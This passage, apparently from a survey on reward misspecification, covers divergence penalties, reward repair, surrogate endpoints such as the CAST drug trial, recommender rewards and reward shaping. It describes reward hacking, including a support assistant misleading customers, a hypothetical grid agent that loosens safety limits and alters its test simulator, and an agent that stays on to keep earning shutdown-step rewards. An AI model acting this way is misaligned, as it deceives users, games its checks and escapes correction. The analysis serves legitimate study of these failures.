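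The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the example above, the reference policy gives an answer with such a large error once in $10^{18}$ attempts, so trial and error alone would probably never find one. But a model might reach one in small steps if each step raised the reward a little. Designers can also remove the tail by capping the reward, though a cap hides real differences among very good answers. Clicks are already capped, since each is worth 0 or 1, but assurance still ruins the outcome because its errors depend on the behaviour, and the light-tail result assumes that they don't.

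### Penalising unfamiliar situations

Two policies can take similar actions at each step and still lead to very different situations. In the diabetes simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the differences add up and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action, instead of comparing only their actions.

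They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average under the new policy of

$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time a policy spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps counting for less. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it barely rises when a rare behaviour becomes a trillion times more common. The policy with the heavy-tailed errors has a KL divergence of 0.003, but the square root of its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. A penalty based on that square root would normally outweigh the policy's gain of 150.

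Their main theorem relates this penalty to the true reward. If the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$ under the reference policy, then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the policy's improvement on the reference policy and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have improved, although nobody has measured it. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

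To apply the theorem to the support assistant, take each behaviour's click rate as its proxy reward and its fix rate as its true reward. These rates have a correlation of 0.68 over the starting mix. The policy with the best guarantee chooses careful repair about 88% of the time and assurance about 12%, and fixes 64% of problems. Its guaranteed gain is nearly 7 percentage points, and its real gain is 10. For a policy that always gives assurance, the right-hand side of the theorem's inequality is far below zero, so the company would have no reason to trust that policy's high click rate.

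Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. Besides the traffic and diabetes simulations, there was a chatbot, a pandemic simulation in which the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered. These are the true rewards, as medians of five runs:

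| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
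| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent for the chatbot, because each episode consists of one answer. The tomato robot trained with the new penalty did even better than one trained on the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the new penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it closed only 11%. A policy that has to stay near the reference policy can't correct much of what that policy gets wrong.

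The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method. Someone with only a proxy couldn't do that, so the results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The method also has to estimate how unusual each situation is, using a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' experiences.

Liu and colleagues found that this second network was often undertrained, so the policy still entered situations that the reference policy never visits. The proxy's correlation under the reference policy is no guide there, and the true reward could be anything. They trained the network for longer and also changed the objective. Their policy maximises its reward under the worst true reward that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy. If $P$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the guaranteed true gain, also in standard deviations, becomes

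$$r\,P-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-P^2}$$

Subtracting $P^2$ makes the guarantee tighter. For the support assistant, the best policy by this formula uses 91% careful repair and 9% assurance. It fixes 65% of problems, and the guaranteed gain of 11 percentage points exactly equals the real gain. The two match because the policy shifts each behaviour's share in proportion to how far its click rate is from the average. The true gain then depends only on $r$, so no worse result is possible for a given $r$.

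Their experiments covered the same five environments. The scores below are in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and the worst cases leave out situations the reference policy never visited.

| Environment | True reward, earlier method | True reward, robust method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
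| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The robust method improved the worst case in all five environments, but its true reward was lower in three of them. Its worst cases were still all below zero, so a designer could not have been certain of beating the reference policy in any environment. These worst cases may be too pessimistic, since they include true rewards that no sensible person would hold. To exclude some of these, Liu and colleagues built a variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The variant raised the true reward in the pandemic simulation to 3.7, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature that was not among the known ones.

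The designer also has to supply $r$, which can't be measured without the true reward. In the traffic simulation, when the actual correlation was 0.3, a policy trained with $r$ at 0.9 had a worst case of −95,100, compared with −268 for a policy trained with $r$ at 0.3. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing better is known.

### Repairing the reward

Penalties leave the faulty reward as it is and limit how far the policy can exploit it. When designers catch a system exploiting its reward, they usually edit the reward and train again instead. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated this process by keeping the designer's proxy and learning a correction to add to it.

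In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, then asks an evaluator to pick the better episode in pairs that contain one episode from the new policy and one from a reference policy. If the original proxy already agrees with the evaluator, the method tries to leave it unchanged. If the proxy ranked the worse episode higher, the method favours lowering that episode's reward over raising the better one's, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that gives some behaviour too much reward. These preferences for small, downward corrections fade over the rounds, in case the assumption behind them is wrong.

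For the support assistant, the first round of training would end in constant assurance. An evaluator who knew which faults were fixed would usually prefer the older conversations. Once the correction took more than 0.31 off the reward for assurance, careful repair would earn the highest reward again. The correction needs to change only one part of the reward, so it can take less feedback than learning a whole reward from scratch. But an evaluator who read only the transcripts might like assurance as much as the customers do, and the correction would then raise the reward for assurance instead of lowering it.

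Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato environments, with three runs in each. After two corrections, it did much better than every alternative except in traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. By the end, in all four environments, it matched or beat every alternative, including the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, and beat the reference policy. It did well even with a randomly initialised reference policy, which suggests that the reference policy is useful mainly as a contrast.

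However, a program simulated all of the evaluations by comparing whole episodes using the true reward, with some random noise, so the method was never tested with evaluators who overlook the same problems as the proxy. The method also comes with a proof that, once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless judgements and comparisons that cover everything either policy might do, which is far more than anyone could collect in a realistic task.

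A repaired reward is still a proxy and can be over-optimised. Training for longer on the final repaired rewards maintained or improved the traffic and pandemic results, but eventually made the diabetes results worse.

### The catastrophe theorem

Marklund and colleagues argue that for a sufficiently capable agent, no reward that people could practically write down in advance would be good enough. Their theorem concerns rewards that score only outcomes, and it depends on a particular definition of catastrophe built from two baselines.

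The first baseline is a policy that knows nothing about the world or what people want, such as a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there. It is useless but harmless. The "contemporary value", $V_0$, is the average true reward of the best such policy. The second baseline is an extremely capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to anything people want. It would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, which would probably make the true reward much lower. The "primordial value", $\bar V$, is the best average true reward from such a goal.

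A policy counts as catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the two baselines. If the threshold is $V_0$, a policy that does slightly worse than the fallen robot is catastrophic. The word can therefore describe anything from a mild failure to the end of civilisation, depending on the threshold and what the rewards represent.

In a more dangerous example, a coding agent manages the software of a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both parts of the reward go up, and so does the risk of a huge blackout. A designer could rule out this trick, but the argument is that there are too many other tricks to list.

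The theorem puts a minimum on how much information about the true reward, measured in bits, the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

$\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues the unrelated goal. $D(a\,\|\,b)$ is $a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$, which grows as safe outcomes become rarer. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried.

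The division by $p_{\text{att}}$ has the largest effect. The designer must fix the reward before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. If only one outcome in a thousand turns out to be attainable, a single safe outcome will almost certainly be out of reach, so the designer needs to describe about a thousand as contingencies.

For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, then $D$ is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. That is 500 megabytes of text, but supplying it through human choices between two options would take at least 4 billion comparisons, because each choice conveys at most one bit.

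Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. They say specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. This seems to confuse the information needed to describe an outcome with the information needed to pick out a safe one, which by their own calculation depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough. Picking out a safe outcome would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare, and they give no measurements showing that.

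The basic theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. That is true in the deterministic world they analyse. But many outcomes differ only in details that the agent doesn't control, such as which customers write in on a given day. An agent might be able to keep the power on whatever those details are, even though any exact sequence of events is extremely improbable. If it could do so with a probability of 0.9, the minimum in the example would fall from 4 billion bits to fewer than 5 bits. The theorem would then no longer prove that the reward is hard to specify, though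 it might still be.

The same paper also proves a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However few bits a designer can supply, there is some proxy that needs no more than that many bits, and some level of optimisation, at which the agent does better than $V_0$. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. Increasing optimisation slightly from zero helps on average, because the proxy favours better policies slightly more often than worse ones.

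This matches the rise at the start of the curves. Under a KL penalty, the first small amount of optimisation helps whenever the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under the starting policy, the condition Laidlaw and colleagues use to define a proxy. Marklund and colleagues say that the right limit on capabilities "yields valuable outcomes", but the theorem guarantees only some improvement on a useless policy, possibly a tiny one, and only for a suitable proxy. Designers can't use it to work out where their own reward will peak.

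In practice, the most important assumption is that the reward stays fixed. In the theorem, the designer supplies the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and what people want is independent of what is attainable. A designer who watches the agent and then changes the reward breaks the first condition. The designer may then no longer need the contingency plan, because they only have to judge the outcomes the agent can reach. In the numerical example, that could reduce the requirement from billions of bits to a few.

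Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and name continual learning of preferences as a possible remedy, though they leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. They also note that companies often freeze a system after training and then deploy it. A frozen system isn't explicitly maximising any reward, so the theorem doesn't directly cover that case either. The theorem best fits a single long stretch of training on an unchanged reward, with an agent capable enough to find the best way of earning it.

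Revision works only if someone notices the problem while there is still time to correct it. The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues lets a policy exploit the faulty reward, then uses the result to correct the reward. This is harmless in a traffic simulation, where no real cars are blocked. On a real power grid, the first sign of trouble could be a blackout. If the agent had altered the simulator, engineers would have lost the chance to foresee the blackout there.

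## When can an early signal stand in for a late outcome?

Some outcomes take years to appear, and designers can't correct a reward until they see what it has produced. A support company may want customers to stay for another year, but an assistant that had to wait a year for each reward would learn very slowly. The company might instead reward an early event that usually goes with staying, such as a customer not calling back within a week. Medical researchers call an event used this way a surrogate.

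Surrogates also reduce the amount of data needed. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gives this as a main motive for using them, because a trial needs fewer patients or less time when a common or early event replaces a rare or distant one. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 3% to 2% and raises the share of patients with a good blood test from 40% to 80%. By the two-standard-error rule, a trial needs about 1,950 patients in each group to detect the difference in deaths, but only 10 to detect the difference in blood tests.

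Internet companies have the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Its standard case is a change to a ranking algorithm, where the company has a week of clicks and likes but wants to know how many people will use the service daily in six months.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

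In the 1980s, extra heartbeats seemed to be a good surrogate for sudden death after a heart attack. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to these beats, in which a main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* says doctors treated extra beats partly because the beats can degenerate into fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Survivors with extra beats were also more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the beats, so it was natural to expect the drugs to save lives.

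The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test this. It recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. In the first phase, doctors tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine on each patient to find a drug that suppressed the extra beats. According to an official summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients continued only if a drug cut their extra beats by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this first phase. The drugs had worked for 1,727 of them, and researchers randomly assigned these patients to the active drug or a placebo.

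The trial therefore gave the drugs every advantage on the surrogate, since it included only patients whose extra beats they could suppress. These are the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of 10 months, from the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989):

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
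| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, which Journal Watch reports, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The moricizine trial ran longer but also ended early because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

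Drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, with no sign of this danger. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a paper on the trial's interim results, contrasts those records with the trial's findings in 1,455 randomised patients. One likely reason the danger went unnoticed is that people with heart disease often die of it, so without a comparison group, a death caused by the drug looks like a death from the disease.

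### Prentice's criteria

Prentice's paper appeared in the same year as the trial's first results. He wanted to reserve the word "surrogate" for measures that support a conclusion about the true outcome. By his definition, a valid test of whether treatments affect the surrogate differently must also be a valid test of whether they affect the outcome differently.

He turned this into two criteria that researchers could check. Let $\lambda_T(t)$ be the rate at which the outcome, such as death, occurs at time $t$ among patients who haven't yet had it. Let $x$ be the treatment and $S(t)$ the history of the surrogate up to that time. Then

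$$\lambda_T(t; S(t), x)=\lambda_T(t; S(t)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_T(t; S(t))\neq\lambda_T(t)$$

The equation on the left means that once we know a patient's surrogate history, knowing their treatment doesn't improve our estimate of their risk. The surrogate must therefore capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. The condition on the right requires only that the surrogate help predict the outcome.

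A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome satisfies the condition on the right but doesn't guarantee the equation on the left. Extra beats predicted sudden death. If patients with the same pattern of beats had faced the same risk with or without the drug, as the equation requires, suppressing the beats should have reduced deaths. Deaths rose instead, so the equation can't have held.

A measure can also be a valid surrogate for some treatments but not others. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be suitable for comparing blood pressure drugs but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. The same caution applies to unfavorable findings about a treatment. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, criticizes doctors for extending the trial's findings to kinds of heart disease that the trial didn't study.

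The equation is hard to satisfy even in a favourable case. Prentice considers whether breast screening trials could count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The death rate would have to be the same for screened and unscreened women, both among those without such a diagnosis and among those with one. The first condition requires a definition of "advanced" that includes nearly every dangerous cancer. The second requires a narrow definition, because a broad one would include cancers that screening catches while they are still easier to treat.

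Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measures that qualify. He cites a large heart disease trial in which blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol improved without the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease. He suggests that lowering a risk factor may take a long time to bring its full benefit and may never undo the earlier damage. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that his criteria are difficult to verify and are equivalent to his definition only for outcomes with two possible values. To verify them, researchers need the data they hoped to avoid collecting, on the treatment, the surrogate and the true outcome together.

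### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that predicts survival and still reduce survival. Suppose 40% of untreated patients have a good reading on some test, and a drug raises this to 80%. Without the drug, survival is 95% for patients with a good reading and 90% for the rest. The drug has a side effect that lowers survival by 4 percentage points in both groups. Overall survival therefore falls from 92% to 90% with the drug.

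| | Share with a good reading | Survival with a good reading | Survival with a poor reading | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 40% | 95% | 90% | 92% |
| Drug | 80% | 91% | 86% | 90% |

The better readings add 0.4 × 5 = 2 points to survival and the side effect takes away 4, so survival falls from 92% to 90%. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Checking the correlation would not reveal the problem, because patients with good readings survive more often in both groups. The problem appears only when we compare patients who have the same reading. Among those with good readings, 95% survive without the drug and 91% with it.

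A good reading is worth only 5 points of survival, so even a drug that gave everyone a good reading could add at most 3 points. A side effect that lowered survival by more than that would outweigh the benefit. When a surrogate is only weakly linked to the outcome, even a small harm that it doesn't capture can therefore make a treatment harmful overall.

The paradox can also arise if the good reading doesn't cause better survival. Patients with strong hearts may tend to have good readings and also live longer. A drug that improved the reading without strengthening the heart would then give no survival benefit, and survival would fall by the full 4 points to 88%. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this problem on digital platforms. People with more free time may use a service more this week and also stay with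 it longer, so a change that increases this week's use looks better for retention than it is.

Reversals seem to be uncommon, at least online. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe did not see them as a prevalent concern, and Microsoft once reported that it couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions often involve content quality. When Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, it lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in a comparison group.

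This evidence is probably incomplete. Companies tend to stop tests that start badly, so they have little long-term data on harmful changes. Drugs may also carry a greater risk of hidden harm than a new page layout, which has fewer ways to cause it.

### Combining several early signals

Several surrogates together might capture nearly all of a treatment's effect, even if each captures only part of it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them by using each person's early signals to predict the late outcome. The method needs an experiment to measure how the treatment changes the early signals, before the late outcomes are available. It also needs historical records to estimate how the same signals relate to the late outcome, though these records needn't include anyone's treatment.

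The surrogate index is the average late outcome $Y$ in the historical records for people with early signals $s$ and background characteristics $x$:

$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

Researchers calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. In a simple randomised experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the average index of the treated group minus that of the untreated group. For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If the graduation rate in the historical records is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading, the predicted gain in graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

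The method depends on three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable once researchers adjust for background characteristics, which randomisation ensures. The early signals must satisfy Prentice's equation, so smaller classes must not improve graduation in ways that test scores don't reflect, such as through better behaviour. And the same signals must predict the same outcomes in both sets of data. A World Bank blog post gives the example of a training programme in Guatemala, where researchers might doubt predictions based on Mexican employment records.

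Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment that followed people at four sites in California for nine years. They hid the long-term outcomes for one site, Riverside, and hid who had received training at the other three. They then used those three sites to predict the long-term effect in Riverside. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments produced an estimate close to the effect measured over nine years. Its standard error was also 35% smaller, a reduction that would otherwise have required about 2.4 times as many people. An index of early outcomes can be more precise than the late outcome itself because it leaves out chance events in later years that are unrelated to the training.

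This was a fairly easy test, since early employment is an early version of the outcome the researchers wanted to predict. They also had the nine-year results, so they could check how many quarters were enough. Someone evaluating a new kind of programme has no long-term results to check against, and Athey and colleagues point out that Prentice's equation cannot be tested without data that link treatment to the late outcome. They therefore propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

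If that equation is false, the index can predict a benefit from a treatment that does harm. For the drug in the surrogate paradox, an index based on records of untreated patients would predict that survival rises from 92% to 94%, but it actually falls to 90%.

Netflix has tested surrogate indices on 200 of its own experiments. According to *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), 79% of the changes that Netflix would have approved using the index also had a significant benefit when measured directly. Using the index, Netflix would have approved 65% of the changes that had a significant benefit when measured directly. This makes the index useful for quick decisions, but the long-term outcomes in these experiments were measured over only two months.

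### Predicted outcomes as rewards

Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, increasingly use predictions like these as rewards. Spotify, for example, wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to, so it multiplies the probability that a user will try a show by the number of days they are likely to listen to it over the next 60 days. A show that 10% of people try and then listen to on 2 days scores 0.2, while one that 5% try and then listen to on 8 days scores 0.4.

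A new show does not yet have 60 days of listening data. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the listening histories of older shows to predict the 60-day total from the first few days and revise the prediction daily. In a simulation with real listening records, they compared this with rewarding a show if the listener came back the next day. The next-day reward did badly, and its losses kept growing even after a system that waited the full 60 days had begun to improve. The system with revised predictions did almost as well as one that knew every outcome immediately.

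Zhang and colleagues also report a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group's system had the same 60-day goal but could learn about a show only from people who had discovered it at least 60 days earlier. The new system increased days of listening per recommendation by more than 50% for recently released shows and by 7% across all shows on that part of the home page. Users tried slightly fewer new shows, so a company that judged the test by that count would have rejected the better system.

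Effects on whether users stay with a service are usually much smaller. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that learns from the predicted long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a live test on 20% of users, it raised weekly retention by 0.021%, which the paper calls highly significant at Kuaishou's scale. At Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a 0.95% to 1.42% rise in clicks on saved items that users had returned to, in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. However, the model had learned to predict these kinds of events, so the rise is weaker evidence that users were more satisfied.

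Engineers mostly choose early signals by correlation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for behaviour during a visit that predicts later visits, and checks that it still predicts them after accounting for other signals. The paper uses these correlations to choose candidates for a live test, which is sensible, but correlations can't show that training a system to increase the behaviour would bring people back.

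### When the system can search for ways to move the surrogate

A learning system changes in response to its reward, whereas a drug stays the same regardless of the blood test doctors use to judge it. In Prentice's terms, every new policy is a new treatment, so his equation would have to hold for every policy training might reach. If it fails for any of them, the causal form of Goodhart's law can apply.

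One workshop participant described how people can cause the same failure. Past experiments might show that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity at 7 days would go up, but it would no longer be a sign that people liked the service.

Suppose the support company finds that 60% of customers don't call back within a week. A year later, 90% of these customers are still with the company, compared with 70% of those who did call back, so 82% stay overall. The company then rewards the assistant when a customer doesn't call back within a week. The assistant learns to tell people that every repair takes ten days to work, and now 95% don't call back within a week. A surrogate index based on the old records would predict that 89% will stay. But the faults are the same as before, so at best 82% will stay, and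 probably fewer once customers realise they waited for nothing.

Adding more early signals, such as whether the customer's connection worked the next day, would help if they revealed this trick. It would also make Prentice's equation more plausible for a fixed treatment. But each added signal also gives a learning system something else to influence, and the index may give weight to one that is easy to change without helping anyone.

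Spotify's system has three protections that the support assistant lacks. It can only choose which podcasts to recommend, so it has few ways to increase listening without some interest from the listener. Early listening also counts towards the 60-day total, so it is part of the outcome as well as a predictor of the rest. Once the full total is known, the system can correct its predictions. None of this proves that people are glad they listened, since 60 days of listening is itself a proxy for satisfaction.

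Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even if a company can run only a few. The support company could keep a random group of customers on the old assistant for a year and compare how many stay. But if it keeps training the new assistant during that year, the result will reflect a series of policies, and the company won't know which helped or did harm. It could freeze one version for the experiment, but by the time the experiment ended, most of its customers would be talking to a different version.

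## What goes wrong when steps towards the outcome are rewarded?

Early signals can also help within a single task. Suppose a repair takes ten actions in the right order, and an untrained support assistant picks each one correctly half the time. It completes the repair about once in 1,024 attempts. If the company rewards only finished repairs, the assistant gets no reward on nearly every attempt and learns nothing from it. If the company also gives a small reward for each correct action, the assistant can start learning from its first attempt.

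Engineers call rewarding steps towards an outcome reward shaping. Unlike a surrogate, which replaces the outcome, a shaping reward is added to the reward for the outcome. A system that goes through the task once still gets the most reward by finishing it, but if it can repeat a rewarded step, the small rewards can add up to more than the final one.

### A bicycle and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a system to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The system rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away.

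OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. Their system instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

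### A model with three states

Marklund and colleagues, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reduce the problem to three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where nothing happens. To reach the goal it must pass through an intermediate state, which has a small cost. These are illustrative numbers:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
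| Common | 0 | Try to leave, with a 1% chance of success at each step |
| Intermediate | −1 | Stay, or move on to the goal |
| Goal | 20 | Return to the common state |

The right policy is to keep trying for the goal. A round trip takes 100 steps on average in the common state and one in each of the others, so the average true reward per step is

$$\frac{20-1}{100+1+1}=\frac{19}{102}\approx 0.19$$

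Suppose the designer gives the agent a proxy reward of 1 in the intermediate state, to encourage it to get that far. A round trip then earns 21 under the proxy instead of 19, or about 0.21 per step. But an agent that reaches the intermediate state and stays there earns 1 per step. Training on the proxy therefore favours staying, which yields a true average reward of −1 per step. This is the worst average any policy can achieve, whereas an agent that never left the common state would average 0.

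Staying in the intermediate state yields more reward than pursuing the goal whenever the proxy reward is above about 0.2, which is a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal.

This is possible because the environment has a high-reward state that the agent can't visit often, and a high-value state that it can visit often but where the true reward is well below average. If either condition fails, the same proxy can be harmless. If the agent's chance of leaving the common state were above about 5.3%, it could reach the goal often enough for pursuing it to earn more than 1 proxy reward per step. If the agent couldn't stay in the intermediate state, it would collect the extra proxy reward only once per trip.

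The AI therapist that earned rewards for short abstentions has both properties. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, but the therapist can ask for a one-minute abstention repeatedly. Marklund and colleagues expect that a provider would notice and fix this behaviour, but they worry that the system would then find another intermediate step to repeat. They also imagine an agent whose designers want it to shut down. If it earns a little reward for each step towards shutdown, it may have a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps.

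### How people's choices produce the same mistake

The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value. An agent that starts there collects a total reward of 19 over the next two steps, while two average steps would bring 0.37. Compared with starting in the common state, starting in the intermediate state is therefore worth about 18.6 more, and starting at the goal about 19.8 more. A proxy that treats some of the intermediate state's value as reward will reward that state too much.

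Marklund and colleagues call this conflation. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ and the value $V$ to degree $\beta$ if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

In the example, a $\beta$ of about 0.1 gives the intermediate state its proxy reward of 1 and leaves the goal's reward at almost exactly 20. Any $\beta$ above about 0.06 keeps the agent away from the goal. For any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the same failure provably occurs if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

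RLHF, which learns the reward from people's comparisons, can reward steps towards the outcome even if no designer intended it to. The learning procedure usually relies on the assumption that people prefer the clip of behaviour that contains more reward. But people also care where a clip ends. They may prefer a clip of a climber one metre below the summit to one of a climber at base camp, although neither has reached the top.

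Suppose each clip shows a single move, and two clips start from the same state but end in states $s$ and $s'$. If people take the value of the last state into account, the chance that they prefer the first clip is $\sigma(V(s)-V(s'))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns a difference into a probability. The learning procedure models the same probability as $\sigma(\hat r(s)-\hat r(s'))$. With enough data, the best fit makes the two differences equal. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value plus a constant, so $\beta$ is 1. In the three-state example, the reward would be 18.6 higher in the intermediate state than in the common state, and the agent would stay in the intermediate state permanently.

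Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the learned reward becomes a mix of reward and value. Using longer clips may not help much, because a small amount of value in the mix is enough to cause the failure.

Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 case in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to get past a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level, which ended the game. The learned reward function also rewarded the agent for being at the top of the ladder, a good sign that it would go on to get the key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

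They admit that their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings. It requires the learned reward to be an exact combination of true reward and value, which a neural network learning from real people will almost never produce. Their main theorem applies only to the three-state example. For more complex environments they offer examples and intuition, and leave a general theorem to future work.

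The failure doesn't depend on an exact combination, which makes the narrow definition less of a problem. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the intermediate state will trap the agent, whatever its source. A more serious gap is that the theory assumes people judge the last state by its value under the best possible policy. Real people may not know what that policy could achieve from there, and nobody has measured how far their estimates carry over into learned rewards.

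### Payments that cancel

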